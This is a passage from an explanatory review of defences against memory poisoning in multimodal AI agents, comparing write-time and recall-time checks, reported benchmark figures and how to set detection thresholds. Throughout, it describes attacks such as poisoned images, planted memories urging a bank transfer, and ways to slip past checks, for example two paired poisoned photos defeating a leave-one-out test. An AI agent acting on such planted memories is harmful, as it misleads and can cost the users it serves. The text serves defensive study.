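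An exception for the user's own statements would solve the allergy problem, since the user is the best available source on their own allergies. But the exception should not extend to everything in the user's pictures, because someone who is right about their allergy can still upload a photo of a false label. For other claims, the system could ask a person. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes VerificAgent, in which people audit candidate memories before the system commits them to a frozen set. Human review would be slow for ordinary lunch photos but reasonable for allergies and medicines.

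An attacker could also exploit the conflict condition by posting a false ingredient list to keep the true claim "contains peanuts" from becoming a belief. The system would correctly detect that its sources disagree, but a disagreement about an allergen should still affect what it recommends.

Evidence for a memory can also be hard to find. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) studied how agents turn conversations into stored memories. Some memories lacked enough support in the passages they cited, but a wider search of the agent's history found support for nearly 60% of those. A check limited to the cited passages would have rejected many sound memories.

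A wider search is also risky, because the agent can combine individually plausible facts into a claim that none of them supports. Suppose it has good evidence that the user ate at a café on Monday and felt ill that night. It might store "the café's food made the user ill" without any evidence that the food was the cause. The study found that scattering evidence across the history can make such combinations harder to reject. Language models produced most of the labels behind these findings, but human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels they checked.

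An attacker could produce the same effect deliberately by planting two innocent-looking memories that do harm only together. *MemPoison* points out that a write-time check can compare a new memory with those already stored, but not with ones that arrive later, and it cannot predict which memories a future question will retrieve together.

### How SAGE-Mem performed

The main test, LoCoMo-Adv, adds unsupported claims to long conversations with pictures. The results in the abstract of *Before It Persists* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, differ from those on Pandey's project page. Both use MMA, the method from Lu and colleagues that scores memories at recall, as the baseline.

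| Result on LoCoMo-Adv | ICML abstract | Project page |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed under attack, baseline | 0.642 | 0.655 |
| Harmless tasks completed under attack, SAGE-Mem | 0.460 | 0.418 |
| Attacks written to memory, SAGE-Mem | None observed | 0.4% |
| Attacks retrieved, SAGE-Mem | None observed | None observed |

The two sets of figures probably come from different runs or different versions of the system. A different threshold would not easily explain the gap, because a stricter one should block more attacks but let the agent complete fewer tasks, and the abstract's figures are better on both.

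Completion falls relative to the baseline by 28% according to the abstract and 36% according to the project page, a large loss of useful work either way. The baseline acts only at recall, so it let every attack into memory, and retrieval rates are a fairer comparison. The project page reports a rate of 15.8% for the baseline and no observed retrievals for SAGE-Mem. RSum, another method in the comparison, did almost as well as SAGE-Mem, with 0.4% of attacks written, 0.8% retrieved and a completion score of 0.410. Most of the benefit may therefore not depend on SAGE-Mem's particular rule.

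The other benchmark, MM-BrowseComp-Adv, tests agents that browse the web. Its attacks try to replace the agent's stored answer, or they work through text in images, picture captions and visual prompts. Pandey added BrowseGuard, a stricter browsing policy built on the same principle. These figures come from the project page.

| Attacks | Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Written | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
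| All five types | SAGE-Mem | 0.198 | 25.5% | 56.4% |
| All five types | BrowseGuard-Extended | 0.095 | 3.7% | 36.9% |
| Answer replacement only | SAGE-Mem | 0.175 | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Answer replacement only | BrowseGuard | 0.153 | None observed | None observed |

The general rule protected stored answers poorly, letting almost two thirds of the attempts reach memory. BrowseGuard blocked all of them. The ICML abstract gives the total as 388, including paraphrased versions, and reports completion scores of 0.155 under attack and 0.160 without an attack. The defence therefore had little effect on task completion there, although the agent completed few tasks even without an attack.

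The results are weaker on the wider set of attacks, which is more relevant to poisoned images. BrowseGuard-Extended cut poisoned writes from about one in four to one in 27, but it halved the completion score. Attackers still got content retrieved 36.9% of the time, so the low write rate did not keep a similar share of the poison away from the agent. The retrieval rate can exceed the write rate if one stored item answers several questions, or if the system also retrieves evidence that it never promoted.

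### What zero successes can prove

BrowseGuard's record of no successes in 388 attempts does not mean that its failure rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

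The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. The result is called the rule of three. If no events occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, which is 0.77% for 388 attempts.

Pandey's project page uses the same rule but gives a bound of 0.3% for writes, which requires about 1,000 trials. The page averages its results over three runs, and three runs of 388 attempts would give 1,164 trials and a bound of 0.26%. But repeating an attack provides less information than trying a different one, and paraphrases of one attack are not fully independent either. The cautious bound is therefore the one for a single run, 0.77%, or somewhat higher.

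At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 54% chance of getting at least one into memory. The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test, so it does not cover an adaptive attack.

The reminder's perfect scores warrant the same caution. Huang and colleagues used 30 calendar files and three language models, for 90 trials of each format. OpenClaw stored no rules from images in those trials, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.3%.

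### What provenance adds

Provenance is a record of where an item came from and what has happened to it since. Independence checks depend on it, but it provides little protection by itself. On ShopBench-Agent, Qian found that tracking provenance reduced attack success through memory from 82.3% to 79.8%. That drop is only slightly larger than the variation of about two points between runs. Provenance can expose a forged or modified record, but the records in these attacks were accurate. An ordinary user had uploaded an already poisoned picture through the normal channel, and nobody had tampered with it in storage.

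Qian adapted this defence from text-only memory and notes that a version designed for both images and text may perform differently. Pandey's results also suggest that source information is not enough. A version of SAGE-Mem for browsing that relied only on a prior judgement of each source was neither safe nor useful. It let 33.3% of answer-replacement attacks into memory, attackers got content retrieved 83.0% of the time, and the completion score was 0.021.

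A system could also use provenance to withhold everything that comes from outside. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), which tests text-only memory, includes such a defence in its comparison. The defence reduced attack success to 2.7% and 2.4% with two language models, but the agent's recall of what users had asked it to remember fell to 9.6%, because most of those requests arrived with outside content and the defence withheld both. A dietary assistant with this defence might fail to recall "I'm allergic to peanuts" because the message came with a photo of a menu.

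SAFE-Mem's method assigns authority to each sentence separately, so the user's sentence keeps the user's authority and the outside text does not. Recall was 86.3% and 85.9% with the two models, higher than with no defence. Attack success was similar to that of the stricter defence with one model and somewhat higher with the other. An image memory could similarly store the user's message, the caption and any text extracted from the picture as separate records. The caption would then not inherit the user's authority, whereas it does when "My dog is a golden retriever" is stored as a plain fact.

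Provenance is also useful after an attack. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, storing the source, version, sensitivity and time of each memory makes later audits, access control and rollback possible. If a packet photo turns out to be false, the developer can use those records to find the captions, facts and summaries that came from it.

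## Checks when a stored image is recalled

Retrieval-time checks can catch poisoned images that write-time checks missed. They can use the user's question and the other recalled memories to test how an image affects the agent's plan.

### Planning with and without a memory

The second stage of CognitiveGuard runs after the agent has retrieved memories for a request. Qian has the agent make a plan with all of them, then plan again with one left out, repeating this for each memory in turn. Sentence-BERT, an encoder for sentences, converts every plan into an embedding. The divergence score for a memory *m* is

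$$D(m) = 1 - \cos\big(e(P),\, e(P_{-m})\big)$$

where *P* is the plan made with all the memories, *P*₋ₘ is the plan made without *m*, and *e* is the embedding. A score of 0 means that leaving out the memory made no measurable difference. The threshold is 0.7, so a memory exceeds it only if the two plans have a cosine similarity below 0.3.

A language model then rates the memory's relevance to the request from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (highly relevant). It does this three times, and the memory fails this check if at least two of the ratings are 2 or lower.

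Suppose a user asks the dietary assistant what to order from a Thai restaurant, and the assistant recalls five items from memory. One is a picnic photo that an attacker has altered to promote a delivery chain.

| Memory left out | Similarity of the two plans | Divergence | Relevance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic photo (poisoned) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Photo of a peanut allergy card | 0.26 | 0.74 | 5, 5, 5 |
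| Photo of the restaurant's menu | 0.55 | 0.45 | 5, 5, 4 |
| Photo of last week's curry | 0.88 | 0.12 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Grocery receipt | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2, 2, 1 |

The picnic photo fails both tests. The allergy card fails only on divergence and the receipt only on relevance, so whether they are flagged depends on whether one failure is enough. Qian's description doesn't say, but the reported false positive rates suggest that a memory has to fail both tests. The rate is 3.2% by default, 1.4% if only a relevance rating of 1 counts as a failure, and 0.9% if the divergence threshold is 0.9. If one failure were enough, the 1.4% would include every harmless memory that fails on divergence, and the 0.9% would include every one that fails on relevance. The default rate could then be at most their sum, 2.3%, rather than 3.2%. The rates vary by about 0.4 points between runs, so this is a strong hint but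 not proof.

If the agent rejected an image only when it failed both checks, it would keep the allergy card. But it would also accept a poisoned photo that suits the request, such as an altered picture of a real Thai meal.

Qian gives no success rate for the second stage alone. Adding it to purification reduced the share of attacks that changed the recommendation through memory from 45.2% to 8.3%, so it stopped about four in five of the attacks that purification had let through. With both stages, attack success varied little, from 8.3% to 11.5% across four models running the agent and from 7.8% to 9.1% across four ways of embedding the plans.

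The check adds one agent run per recalled memory and, if the judge rates every memory, three ratings per memory. With Qian's default of five memories, each request takes five extra runs and 15 ratings. A lighter version uses a smaller model and three memories, reducing this to three extra runs and nine ratings. Against this version, 12.1% of attacks succeeded. Running the plans in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of runs.

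The system can also save work by checking only high-stakes requests, which Qian defines as those involving products over $100 or categories such as health and finance. An attacker promoting a $60 lamp would then avoid the check.

### What a changed plan can prove

A memory can change the plan without being malicious, as the allergy card shows. Qian found that high divergence correlated with the presence of an attack at 0.82, and that divergence scores correlated with human judgements at 0.89 on 200 labelled samples. But Qian does not report a separate false positive rate for true memories that ought to change the plan, so the worry about allergy cards rests on reasoning rather than measurement. The overall false positive rate of 3.2% does not settle it, because most harmless memories may have little influence on the plan.

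The check could also miss an attack. Two plans for buying a desk could differ only in the brand, which is all the attacker cares about, and sentences that share most of their words tend to have similar embeddings. The divergence might therefore be well below 0.7. The low attack success in Qian's test suggests that the plans there usually differed in more than a brand name. An attacker who optimised the picture for low divergence still succeeded only 12.3% of the time, but one who wanted a subtler change could be harder to catch.

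Some of the divergence may also come from chance. Qian's agent generates its plans with some randomness, so two runs with identical memories can produce different plans. Qian acknowledges that the score may not separate this normal variation from the effect of an attack. One more run with the same memories would show how much the plans vary by chance.

Leaving out one memory at a time can also miss poisoned photos that have the same effect. Suppose two poisoned photos both promote the same delivery chain. If the system removes either one, the other still steers the plan to that chain, so both divergence scores stay near 0 and both photos pass. A near copy further down the ranking could protect a single poisoned photo in a similar way. Qian's formula removes the memory from the whole store, so if the agent searches again, the copy can move up into the top five.

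Qian found that two poisoned memories with the same target strengthen the attack by 6.7 points, but did not measure how often the check misses such a pair. Qian also reports that intervening on a single poisoned memory lowers the goal-hit rate by 75.4 points. The whole of CognitiveGuard achieves exactly the same drop, from 85.1% to 9.7%, so the 75.4-point figure may not isolate the effect of removing one memory.

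MemVenom, an attack on web agents that plants several linked memories, provides indirect evidence of the weakness. When Zhang and colleagues left out the picture containing the instruction to put recalled memories first, the attack still succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 94.0% with the full set. A check that removed only that picture would often get the same malicious plan again and clear it. But the attack never succeeded without the memory that responds to the visual mark, so a check that removed that memory and repeated the search would probably see a large change.

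The obvious remedy is to remove memories in groups. With five memories, removing each one and each pair in turn takes 15 extra runs, and removing every possible group takes 31. Qian calls such stronger tests computationally prohibitive and leaves them to future work.

Without extra runs, a system could search the agent's written reasoning for details that appear in a stored image but not in the user's request. In 78.3% of the successful attacks that Qian attributed to memory, the reasoning mentioned something from the poisoned image that was not in the request. But the reasoning should also mention details from genuine memories, such as peanuts when the agent recalls an allergy card. About one in five of the attacks also left no direct trace in the reasoning.

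### Comparing the reasoning behind several memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares recalled memories with one another. The paper argues that a poisoned record can look sensible by itself and do harm only in a particular context. For example, "Always prioritise urgent-looking emails" is reasonable advice in general but harmful when a phishing email arrives. A model reading that record alone would have no reason to reject it, but the record's effect on the current request may stand out from the effects of the other memories.

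The method has four steps:

1. For each recalled memory separately, a model works out what the memory implies for the request and reduces this to a short chain of things and relations.
2. A judge model reads all the chains and writes a consensus plan.
3. The judge compares each chain with the consensus, and the system drops any memory whose chain is inconsistent with it.
4. The system saves the rejected chains as "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if it finds a close match.

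Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard only on text. In one test, an attack called AgentPoison planted records directly in the memory of an agent that answers questions from health records. Without a defence, the agent retrieved the poisoned records every time, and the attack always succeeded. The table compares A-MemGuard with an auditor, a language model that reads the recalled entries and deletes anything manipulative. DPR and REALM are two methods of searching the memory.

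| Model and search method | Poison retrieved: auditor | Poison retrieved: A-MemGuard | Attack succeeded end to end: auditor | Attack succeeded end to end: A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 46.8% | 2.1% | 100% | 36.2% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 40.4% | 2.1% | 72.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 46.8% | 2.1% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 42.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 6.4% |

The conference abstract of *A-MemGuard* claims a reduction in attack success of over 95%. That fits the retrieval figures here, but the end-to-end reduction is smaller, at 64% to 94%, and only 11% to 36% on a general question-answering task. Against an attack carried out through ordinary conversation, A-MemGuard lowered success from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

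The attack's end-to-end success rate was 36.2%, which is odd because the agent retrieved the poison for only 2.1% of questions. The end-to-end rate may include mistakes that the agent would have made anyway. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/47, which suggests that the test had 47 questions and that each one changes a rate by about two percentage points.

Comparing memories works better when the agent recalls more of them. With Llama and DPR, the attack's end-to-end success rate fell from 42.1% with two recalled memories to 4.3% with eight, and accuracy on harmless questions rose from 46.8% to 66.0%. The comparison matters more than the lessons. At the usual setting of four memories, the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time with neither the lessons nor the comparison, and 40.6% with the comparison alone. The whole defence roughly doubled the text the models had to process, from about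 3,600 tokens (word fragments) to 7,800. The auditor used slightly more.

A version that needs less computation replaces the judge with a fast filter, which measures how far each chain's embedding is from the average embedding. The filter never prevented the agent from retrieving the poisoned record, and the attack succeeded at least 72.3% of the time at every threshold tried.

This defence depends on most recalled memories being harmless, which Wei and colleagues state as an assumption. An attacker who plants three of the four recalled memories can control the consensus. Even without an attacker, the majority can be wrong. If the dietary assistant recalls three photos of peanut noodles that the user bought for friends and one photo of an allergy card, three reasoning chains lead to "order the peanut noodles" and one leads to "avoid peanuts". A judge that followed the majority would drop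 the allergy card and save the reasoning as a lesson, making the agent less likely to avoid peanuts next time.

Wei and colleagues report that harmful and harmless records shared less than 1% of their extracted relations, which they present as evidence that harmful memories stand out. But they do not report the overlap between two sets of harmless records, which might also be small because relations extracted from free text are often unique to a single record.

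For images, the method should work best when other memories cover the same subject, as with the altered photo of the dog Milo. In the pesto pasta example, there is no consensus among memories to check the picture against.

### Reliability scores and abstention

MMA, the method that Lu and colleagues developed, gives each recalled memory a reliability score:

$$C(m) = w_s S(m) + w_t T(m) + w_c A(m), \qquad T(m) = 2^{-\Delta t/h}$$

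*S* is a fixed level of trust in the source. *T* is freshness, which halves with every *h* days of the memory's age Δ*t*. *A* is agreement with the other recalled memories, based on how similar their embeddings are and how reliable those memories are. The weights *w* add up to 1. The agent relies more on high-scoring memories and can decline to answer if the support is too weak.

Suppose the three weights are equal and freshness halves every 30 days. A user's 60-day-old allergy card might have a source score of 1.0, a freshness of 0.25 and an agreement of 0.4, for a total of 0.55. A two-day-old poisoned photo from a forum might have a source score of 0.4, a freshness of 0.95 and an agreement of 0.5, for a total of 0.62, which ranks it above the allergy card. Lowering scores with age suits restaurant opening hours much better than allergies. Agreement is also a rough measure, because "contains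 peanuts" and "contains no peanuts" are worded similarly and may have similar embeddings, in which case the score would count a contradiction as support.

Lu and colleagues tested MMA with images, but the images were not poisoned. Their benchmark, MMA-Bench, generates conversations of ten sessions over about six months, in which one user is usually right and another is usually wrong. The unreliable user then contradicts the reliable one and posts a picture.

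In some conversations, the picture shows that the unreliable user is right this time. MMA reached the correct verdict in 41.2% of these, probably seven of 17, since the published rates for this type are all multiples of 1/17. The comparison system, MIRIX, never did. The score can therefore help an agent use evidence it would otherwise miss. This is not a good sign for security, though, because the correct verdict required believing a picture from someone with a poor record. An agent that does this could also wrongly believe a poisoned picture from an untrustworthy account.

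Other conversations contain no valid evidence, and the agent should answer "unknown". In the benchmark, the agent places a bet. It gets the top score of 1 if it abstains and holds back the whole stake, and a negative score if it guesses confidently. MMA scored 0.69 when it received captions and −0.38 when it received the actual images. Lu and colleagues call this the "Visual Placebo Effect", in which the mere presence of a picture makes the model act as if it had evidence. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same effect when it could read the entire conversation without a memory search, and its score fell from 0.85 to 0.23. MIRIX scored 1.00 only because it failed to find the relevant memories and answered "unknown" by default.

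On LoCoMo, a set of long text conversations without attacks, MMA declined to answer more of the 1,542 questions than MIRIX did (98 against 35), but it also gave more wrong answers (335 against 317). Its accuracy was 72.3%, five points lower than MIRIX's. Removing the agreement component cut MMA's wrong answers to 298. According to Lu and colleagues, memories from ordinary conversation often share a theme without bearing on the same fact, so agreement between them is mostly noise. In tests with images and no valid evidence, however, removing that component lowered the score from −0.38 to −0.69. A developer would therefore have to choose the components according to what the agent stores.

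### Screening recalled entries

A simpler approach is to have a model or a set of rules inspect the recalled entries without comparing plans or memories. An auditor of this kind in Wei and colleagues' tests removed more than half of the poisoned records, but the attack still succeeded every time in three of the four configurations. They also cite an earlier benchmark, Agent Security Bench, in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories.

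For images, the closest test is Qian's adaptation of TrustRAG, a defence originally designed for text. It discards recalled pictures whose embeddings are not close enough to the request, then asks GPT-4 whether the agent's recommendation is consistent with what it recalled. This lowered the share of attacks that succeeded through memory from 82.3% to 48.7%, nearly as far as purification did. Both steps can miss attacks, because an attacker optimises the picture to be close to the request, and a recommendation that follows a poisoned memory is consistent with it.

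Zhang and colleagues tried two general safeguards against MemVenom: a set of fixed safety rules and Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. The table shows how often agents in two of the study's web-agent frameworks both retrieved the planted memory and carried out the attacker's goal.

| Safeguard | SeeAct | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.97% | 80.15% |
| Fixed safety rules | 77.65% | 75.97% |
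| Llama Guard | 75.89% | 50.71% |

Llama Guard prevented about 19% of the otherwise successful attacks on SeeAct and 37% of those on the ReAct agent. The fixed rules did almost as well on SeeAct but prevented only 5% on the ReAct agent. The attack success rates without safeguards are identical to those for phishing with Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the four models in the main experiment, so these results probably cover only that model and goal. The safeguards could do better or worse with other models or goals.

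Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defence needs to consider where a memory came from, how the agent retrieved it and whether it fits the user's task. In one of their examples, a user asks for a highly rated Cadillac dealer near a certain postcode, and the agent recalls a memory with an instruction to open a bank page and transfer ten demo dollars as a "required verification step" before continuing. A classifier that reads only the memory might take this for a routine payment instruction, but the user's task of finding a car dealer does not require a bank transfer.

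## Setting thresholds and limiting false alarms

A stricter threshold on a check's score stops more attacks but also flags more harmless items. Qian measured both effects for CognitiveGuard by varying the threshold on its divergence score, which compares the agent's plans with and without a memory. Qian counted an attack as successful if the poisoned memory changed the recommendation.

| Divergence threshold | False positive rate | Attack success | F1 score |
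|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4% | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 7.2% | 6.8% | 0.81 |
| 0.7 (default) | 3.2% | 8.3% | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 15.4% | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 0.74 |

The check flags a memory when its divergence exceeds the threshold, so lower thresholds are stricter. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the false positive rate by 4.0 points and increases the share of attacks that get through by only 1.5 points. Raising it further to 0.8 cuts the false positive rate by another 1.4 points but increases the share of attacks that get through by another 7.1 points.

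### Why the best F1 score can mislead

Qian calls 0.7 optimal because it has the highest F1 score. For a detector, F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged items that are poisoned, with recall *R*, the share of poisoned items that the check flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. It also depends on the share of test items that are poisoned, because more harmless items mean more false alarms and lower precision. If attack success is the share of poisoned items missed, the rates in the table give a threshold of 0.7 the highest F1 when half the items are poisoned. When one item in 10,000 is poisoned, 0.9 has the highest F1, but it is only 0.016.

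Qian does not report the mix of poisoned and harmless items behind the five F1 scores. If recall is one minus the attack success rate, the scores imply poisoned shares from 4% to 16%, so no single mix fits all five. That assumption is therefore probably not exactly right in this test. Some attacks fail without any check flagging them.

A defender can also change CognitiveGuard's relevance rule, which normally fails memories rated 2 or lower out of 5. Failing only memories rated 1 gave 12.7% attack success and 1.4% false positives. Both figures are lower than those for a divergence threshold of 0.8, so a defender who wants fewer false alarms may do better to change the relevance rule than the divergence threshold. Failing memories rated 3 or lower gave 6.1% attack success and 7.8% false positives, close to the results for a divergence threshold of 0.6.

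### When poisoned images are rare

Suppose a service checks a million images and 100 of them are poisoned. A check that catches 90% of poisoned images and has a false positive rate of 3.2% produces these flags:

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 32,000 |

Only about one flag in 357 is correct. If a person spent 30 seconds on each flag, reviewing them all would take about 267 hours, or about three hours for every poisoned image found.

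In general, if a share *π* of the images is poisoned, and the check flags a share *r* of the poisoned images and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

The share *π* is the base rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson. Axelsson argued that an intrusion detection system needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher adds that people still lack a clear idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

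By the formula, the check in this example could raise only 90 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless images if half of all flags are to be correct. That is a false positive rate of 0.009%. The lowest false positive rate in Qian's table is 100 times higher.

A check with low precision can still be worth running if a false alarm does little harm. An automatic system might leave a flagged photo out of one recommendation, which the user may never notice. The same false alarm would matter much more if it interrupted the user or took up a human reviewer's time.

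### Weighing missed attacks against false alarms

To choose between thresholds, the defender can compare the expected cost per item. Let *m* be the share of attacks that get through, *c*ₘ the cost of one such attack and *c*_f the cost of one false alarm:

$$C = \pi\, m\, c_m + (1-\pi)\, f\, c_f$$

Take a stricter threshold *a* and a looser threshold *b*. The stricter one is cheaper if the attacks it prevents cost more than the false alarms it adds:

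$$\pi\, c_m\,(m_b - m_a) > (1-\pi)\, c_f\,(f_a - f_b)$$

Rearranging gives the number of false alarms that one missed attack must be worth:

$$\frac{c_m}{c_f} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{f_a - f_b}{m_b - m_a}$$

If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, the first fraction on the right is 9,999. If Qian's attack success rate is used as the miss rate, the second fraction for comparing thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.014/0.071, and the product is about 1,970. The default threshold of 0.7 is therefore better than 0.8 only if a missed attack does more harm than about 1,970 false alarms.

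Repeating this calculation for each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives the range in which each threshold has the lowest loss. The first row uses Qian's attack success rate of 45.2% for purification alone, on the assumption that purification raises no false alarms.

| Cheapest option | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, if 1 in 100 is poisoned | The same, if 1 in 10,000 is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
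| No check at recall | below 5 | below 540 |
| 0.9 | 5 to 7 | 540 to 690 |
| 0.8 | 7 to 20 | 690 to 1,970 |
| 0.7 | 20 to 264 | 1,970 to 26,700 |
| 0.6 | 264 to 303 | 26,700 to 30,600 |
| 0.5 | above 303 | above 30,600 |

The default threshold is the cheapest over a wide range of costs, so it is a reasonable starting point, but many applications fall outside that range. Suppose a false alarm costs 10 cents and one image in 10,000 is poisoned. An attack that makes someone buy a $60 lamp they did not want costs as much as 600 false alarms, so a threshold of 0.9 is better. An attack that leads to a $5,000 hospital bill costs as much as 50,000 false alarms, so 0.5 is better.

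These boundaries are approximate. Qian's false positive rate at 0.7 varies by about 0.4 points between runs, which is enough to move the boundary of 1,970 to anywhere between about 1,400 and 2,500.

False alarms also differ in how much harm they do. Losing a holiday photo from a restaurant recommendation does little harm, but losing the photo of a peanut allergy card could harm the user as much as an attack. If one false alarm in 1,000 is that serious, a missed attack is at most 1,000 times as harmful as the average false alarm. When one image in 10,000 is poisoned, the threshold that minimises expected harm is then no stricter than 0.8. A medical assistant might therefore need a gentler response to a flag, such as asking the user, before it can use a strict threshold.

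The harm from a false alarm also depends on when the check runs. If a check rejects a harmless photo at write time, the agent can't use that photo in any future session unless the system keeps a copy elsewhere. A check at retrieval time leaves the photo in the store, so the agent can still use it for another request, but the photo may repeatedly fail the same check.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both the operating cost of a detection system and the damage from attacks it misses. The operating cost is the same at every threshold, so it does not affect which threshold is best, but it can determine whether the check is worth running. If one recalled memory in 10,000 is poisoned and each request recalls five, an agent handles about 2,000 requests for every poisoned memory it recalls. CognitiveGuard needs one extra agent run per memory, or 10,000 extra runs over those requests.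 It lowers attack success by 36.9 points compared with purification alone, so preventing one attack takes roughly 27,000 extra runs.

### From one memory to a whole request

A low false positive rate per memory can become a high one per request. If each of *k* harmless memories has an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With five memories per request and a false alarm rate of 3.2%, the chance that a harmless request loses at least one memory is 1 − 0.968⁵, or about 15%.

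| Divergence threshold | False positives per memory | Requests with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 7.2% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 3.2% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 4% |

The last column assumes that Qian's rates are per memory. CognitiveGuard flags individual memories, but Qian doesn't say whether the false positive rate counts memories or requests. If 3.2% of requests contain a false alarm, the rate per memory is only about 0.65%. The chance of at least one false alarm over 20 requests would then be 48%, compared with 96% if the 3.2% rate is per memory.

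False alarms also tend to occur together. In Bhowmik's text-only runs, 14.9% of questions lost at least one of their ten memories, compared with the roughly 20% expected if false alarms had occurred independently at the same rate per memory. The same could happen with images if an unusual request makes several memories look suspicious at once. If each of five memories has a 3.2% chance of a false alarm, the chance that a request triggers at least one is between 3.2%, if all false alarms coincide, and 16%, if no two ever do.

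A defender can avoid this conversion by setting the threshold for whole requests. For each harmless request, the system records only the highest score among its memories. It then sets the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it.

### Setting a threshold from harmless scores

Because poisoned examples are scarce and harmless ones are easy to collect, Gowda's text-memory defence MEMSAD sets its threshold using only the scores of harmless examples, usually at two standard deviations above their average.

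If harmless scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them lie above that threshold. Other distributions can put up to 20% there, so the rule does not guarantee a particular false positive rate. The average and standard deviation are also uncertain when they come from few examples. With 50 harmless entries, Gowda's bound puts the threshold within 0.044 of its ideal value with 95% probability. By Gowda's formula, that margin is about one standard deviation. A threshold that much too low would flag about 16% of harmless entries if their scores follow a bell curve. With 200 entries, the bound shrinks to 0.022, and Gowda measured an error of 0.014.

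Split conformal calibration avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution by using ranks. The defender scores *n* harmless items, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and chooses a target false positive rate *α*. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026), which uses the method to decide when to send a prediction for further checking, gives the standard rule for the rank:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

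The brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the *k*th score, and the check flags anything above it.

Suppose nine harmless photos have divergence scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45 and 0.74, and the defender accepts a false positive rate of 20%. Then *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.45. The check would flag the photo at 0.74, which might be an allergy card. The rule limits how often the check flags harmless photos, but it does not prevent the check from flagging the most important ones.

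*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a paper on control systems, gives a short proof. If a new harmless item comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (lowest) to 10. It exceeds the eighth-lowest of the original scores only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens with probability 2/10. In general, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 − *k*/(*n* + 1), which the choice of *k* keeps at or below *α*.

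A stricter guarantee needs more harmless items. For a 1% target with 98 scores, the rule calls for the score at rank 99, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the check never flags anything. With 99 scores, the threshold is the highest score.

| Target false positive rate | Harmless scores needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 3.2% | 31 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.009% | 11,111 |

At the rate in the last row, half the flags in the earlier example would be correct. Few people have 11,111 photos that someone has confirmed to be harmless, so a service aiming for that rate would have to pool scores from many users.

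Even with enough scores, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A defender whose 99 photos happen to score unusually low will set the threshold too low. A defender aiming for a 1% false positive rate will get more than 2% if all 99 scores fall within the lowest 98% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5%.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound that applies to the particular threshold a defender ends up with. With 95% confidence, the true rate exceeds the target by at most

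$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

This margin is 9.6 percentage points for 200 scores, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 scores. The bound is cautious because it covers every possible threshold and distribution, so the actual error is usually smaller.

The harmless scores must also come from items that developers did not use to train the detector, because a model often scores items it was trained on differently from new ones. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of agents that take commands from brain signals, measured this effect with a confirmation check. The check was meant to accept at most 5% of wrong commands. It accepted 5.3% when calibrated on separate data and 9.1% when calibrated on data also used to train it.

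### Conformal calibration in MemShield

*MemShield*, a defence for text memory, uses conformal calibration to set the threshold for a language model that judges recalled memories. The model gives each memory a probability of being malicious, and the system keeps the highest probability among the four memories recalled for a question. The threshold therefore applies to the whole set, and false alarms do not accumulate from one memory to the next.

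The defence uses 30 clean sets of memories and *α* = 0.05, and states this bound:

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{N+1} = 0.05 + \frac{1}{31} \approx 8.2\%$$

The standard rank rule would guarantee 5% without the extra term, so MemShield may use a simpler version of the rule.

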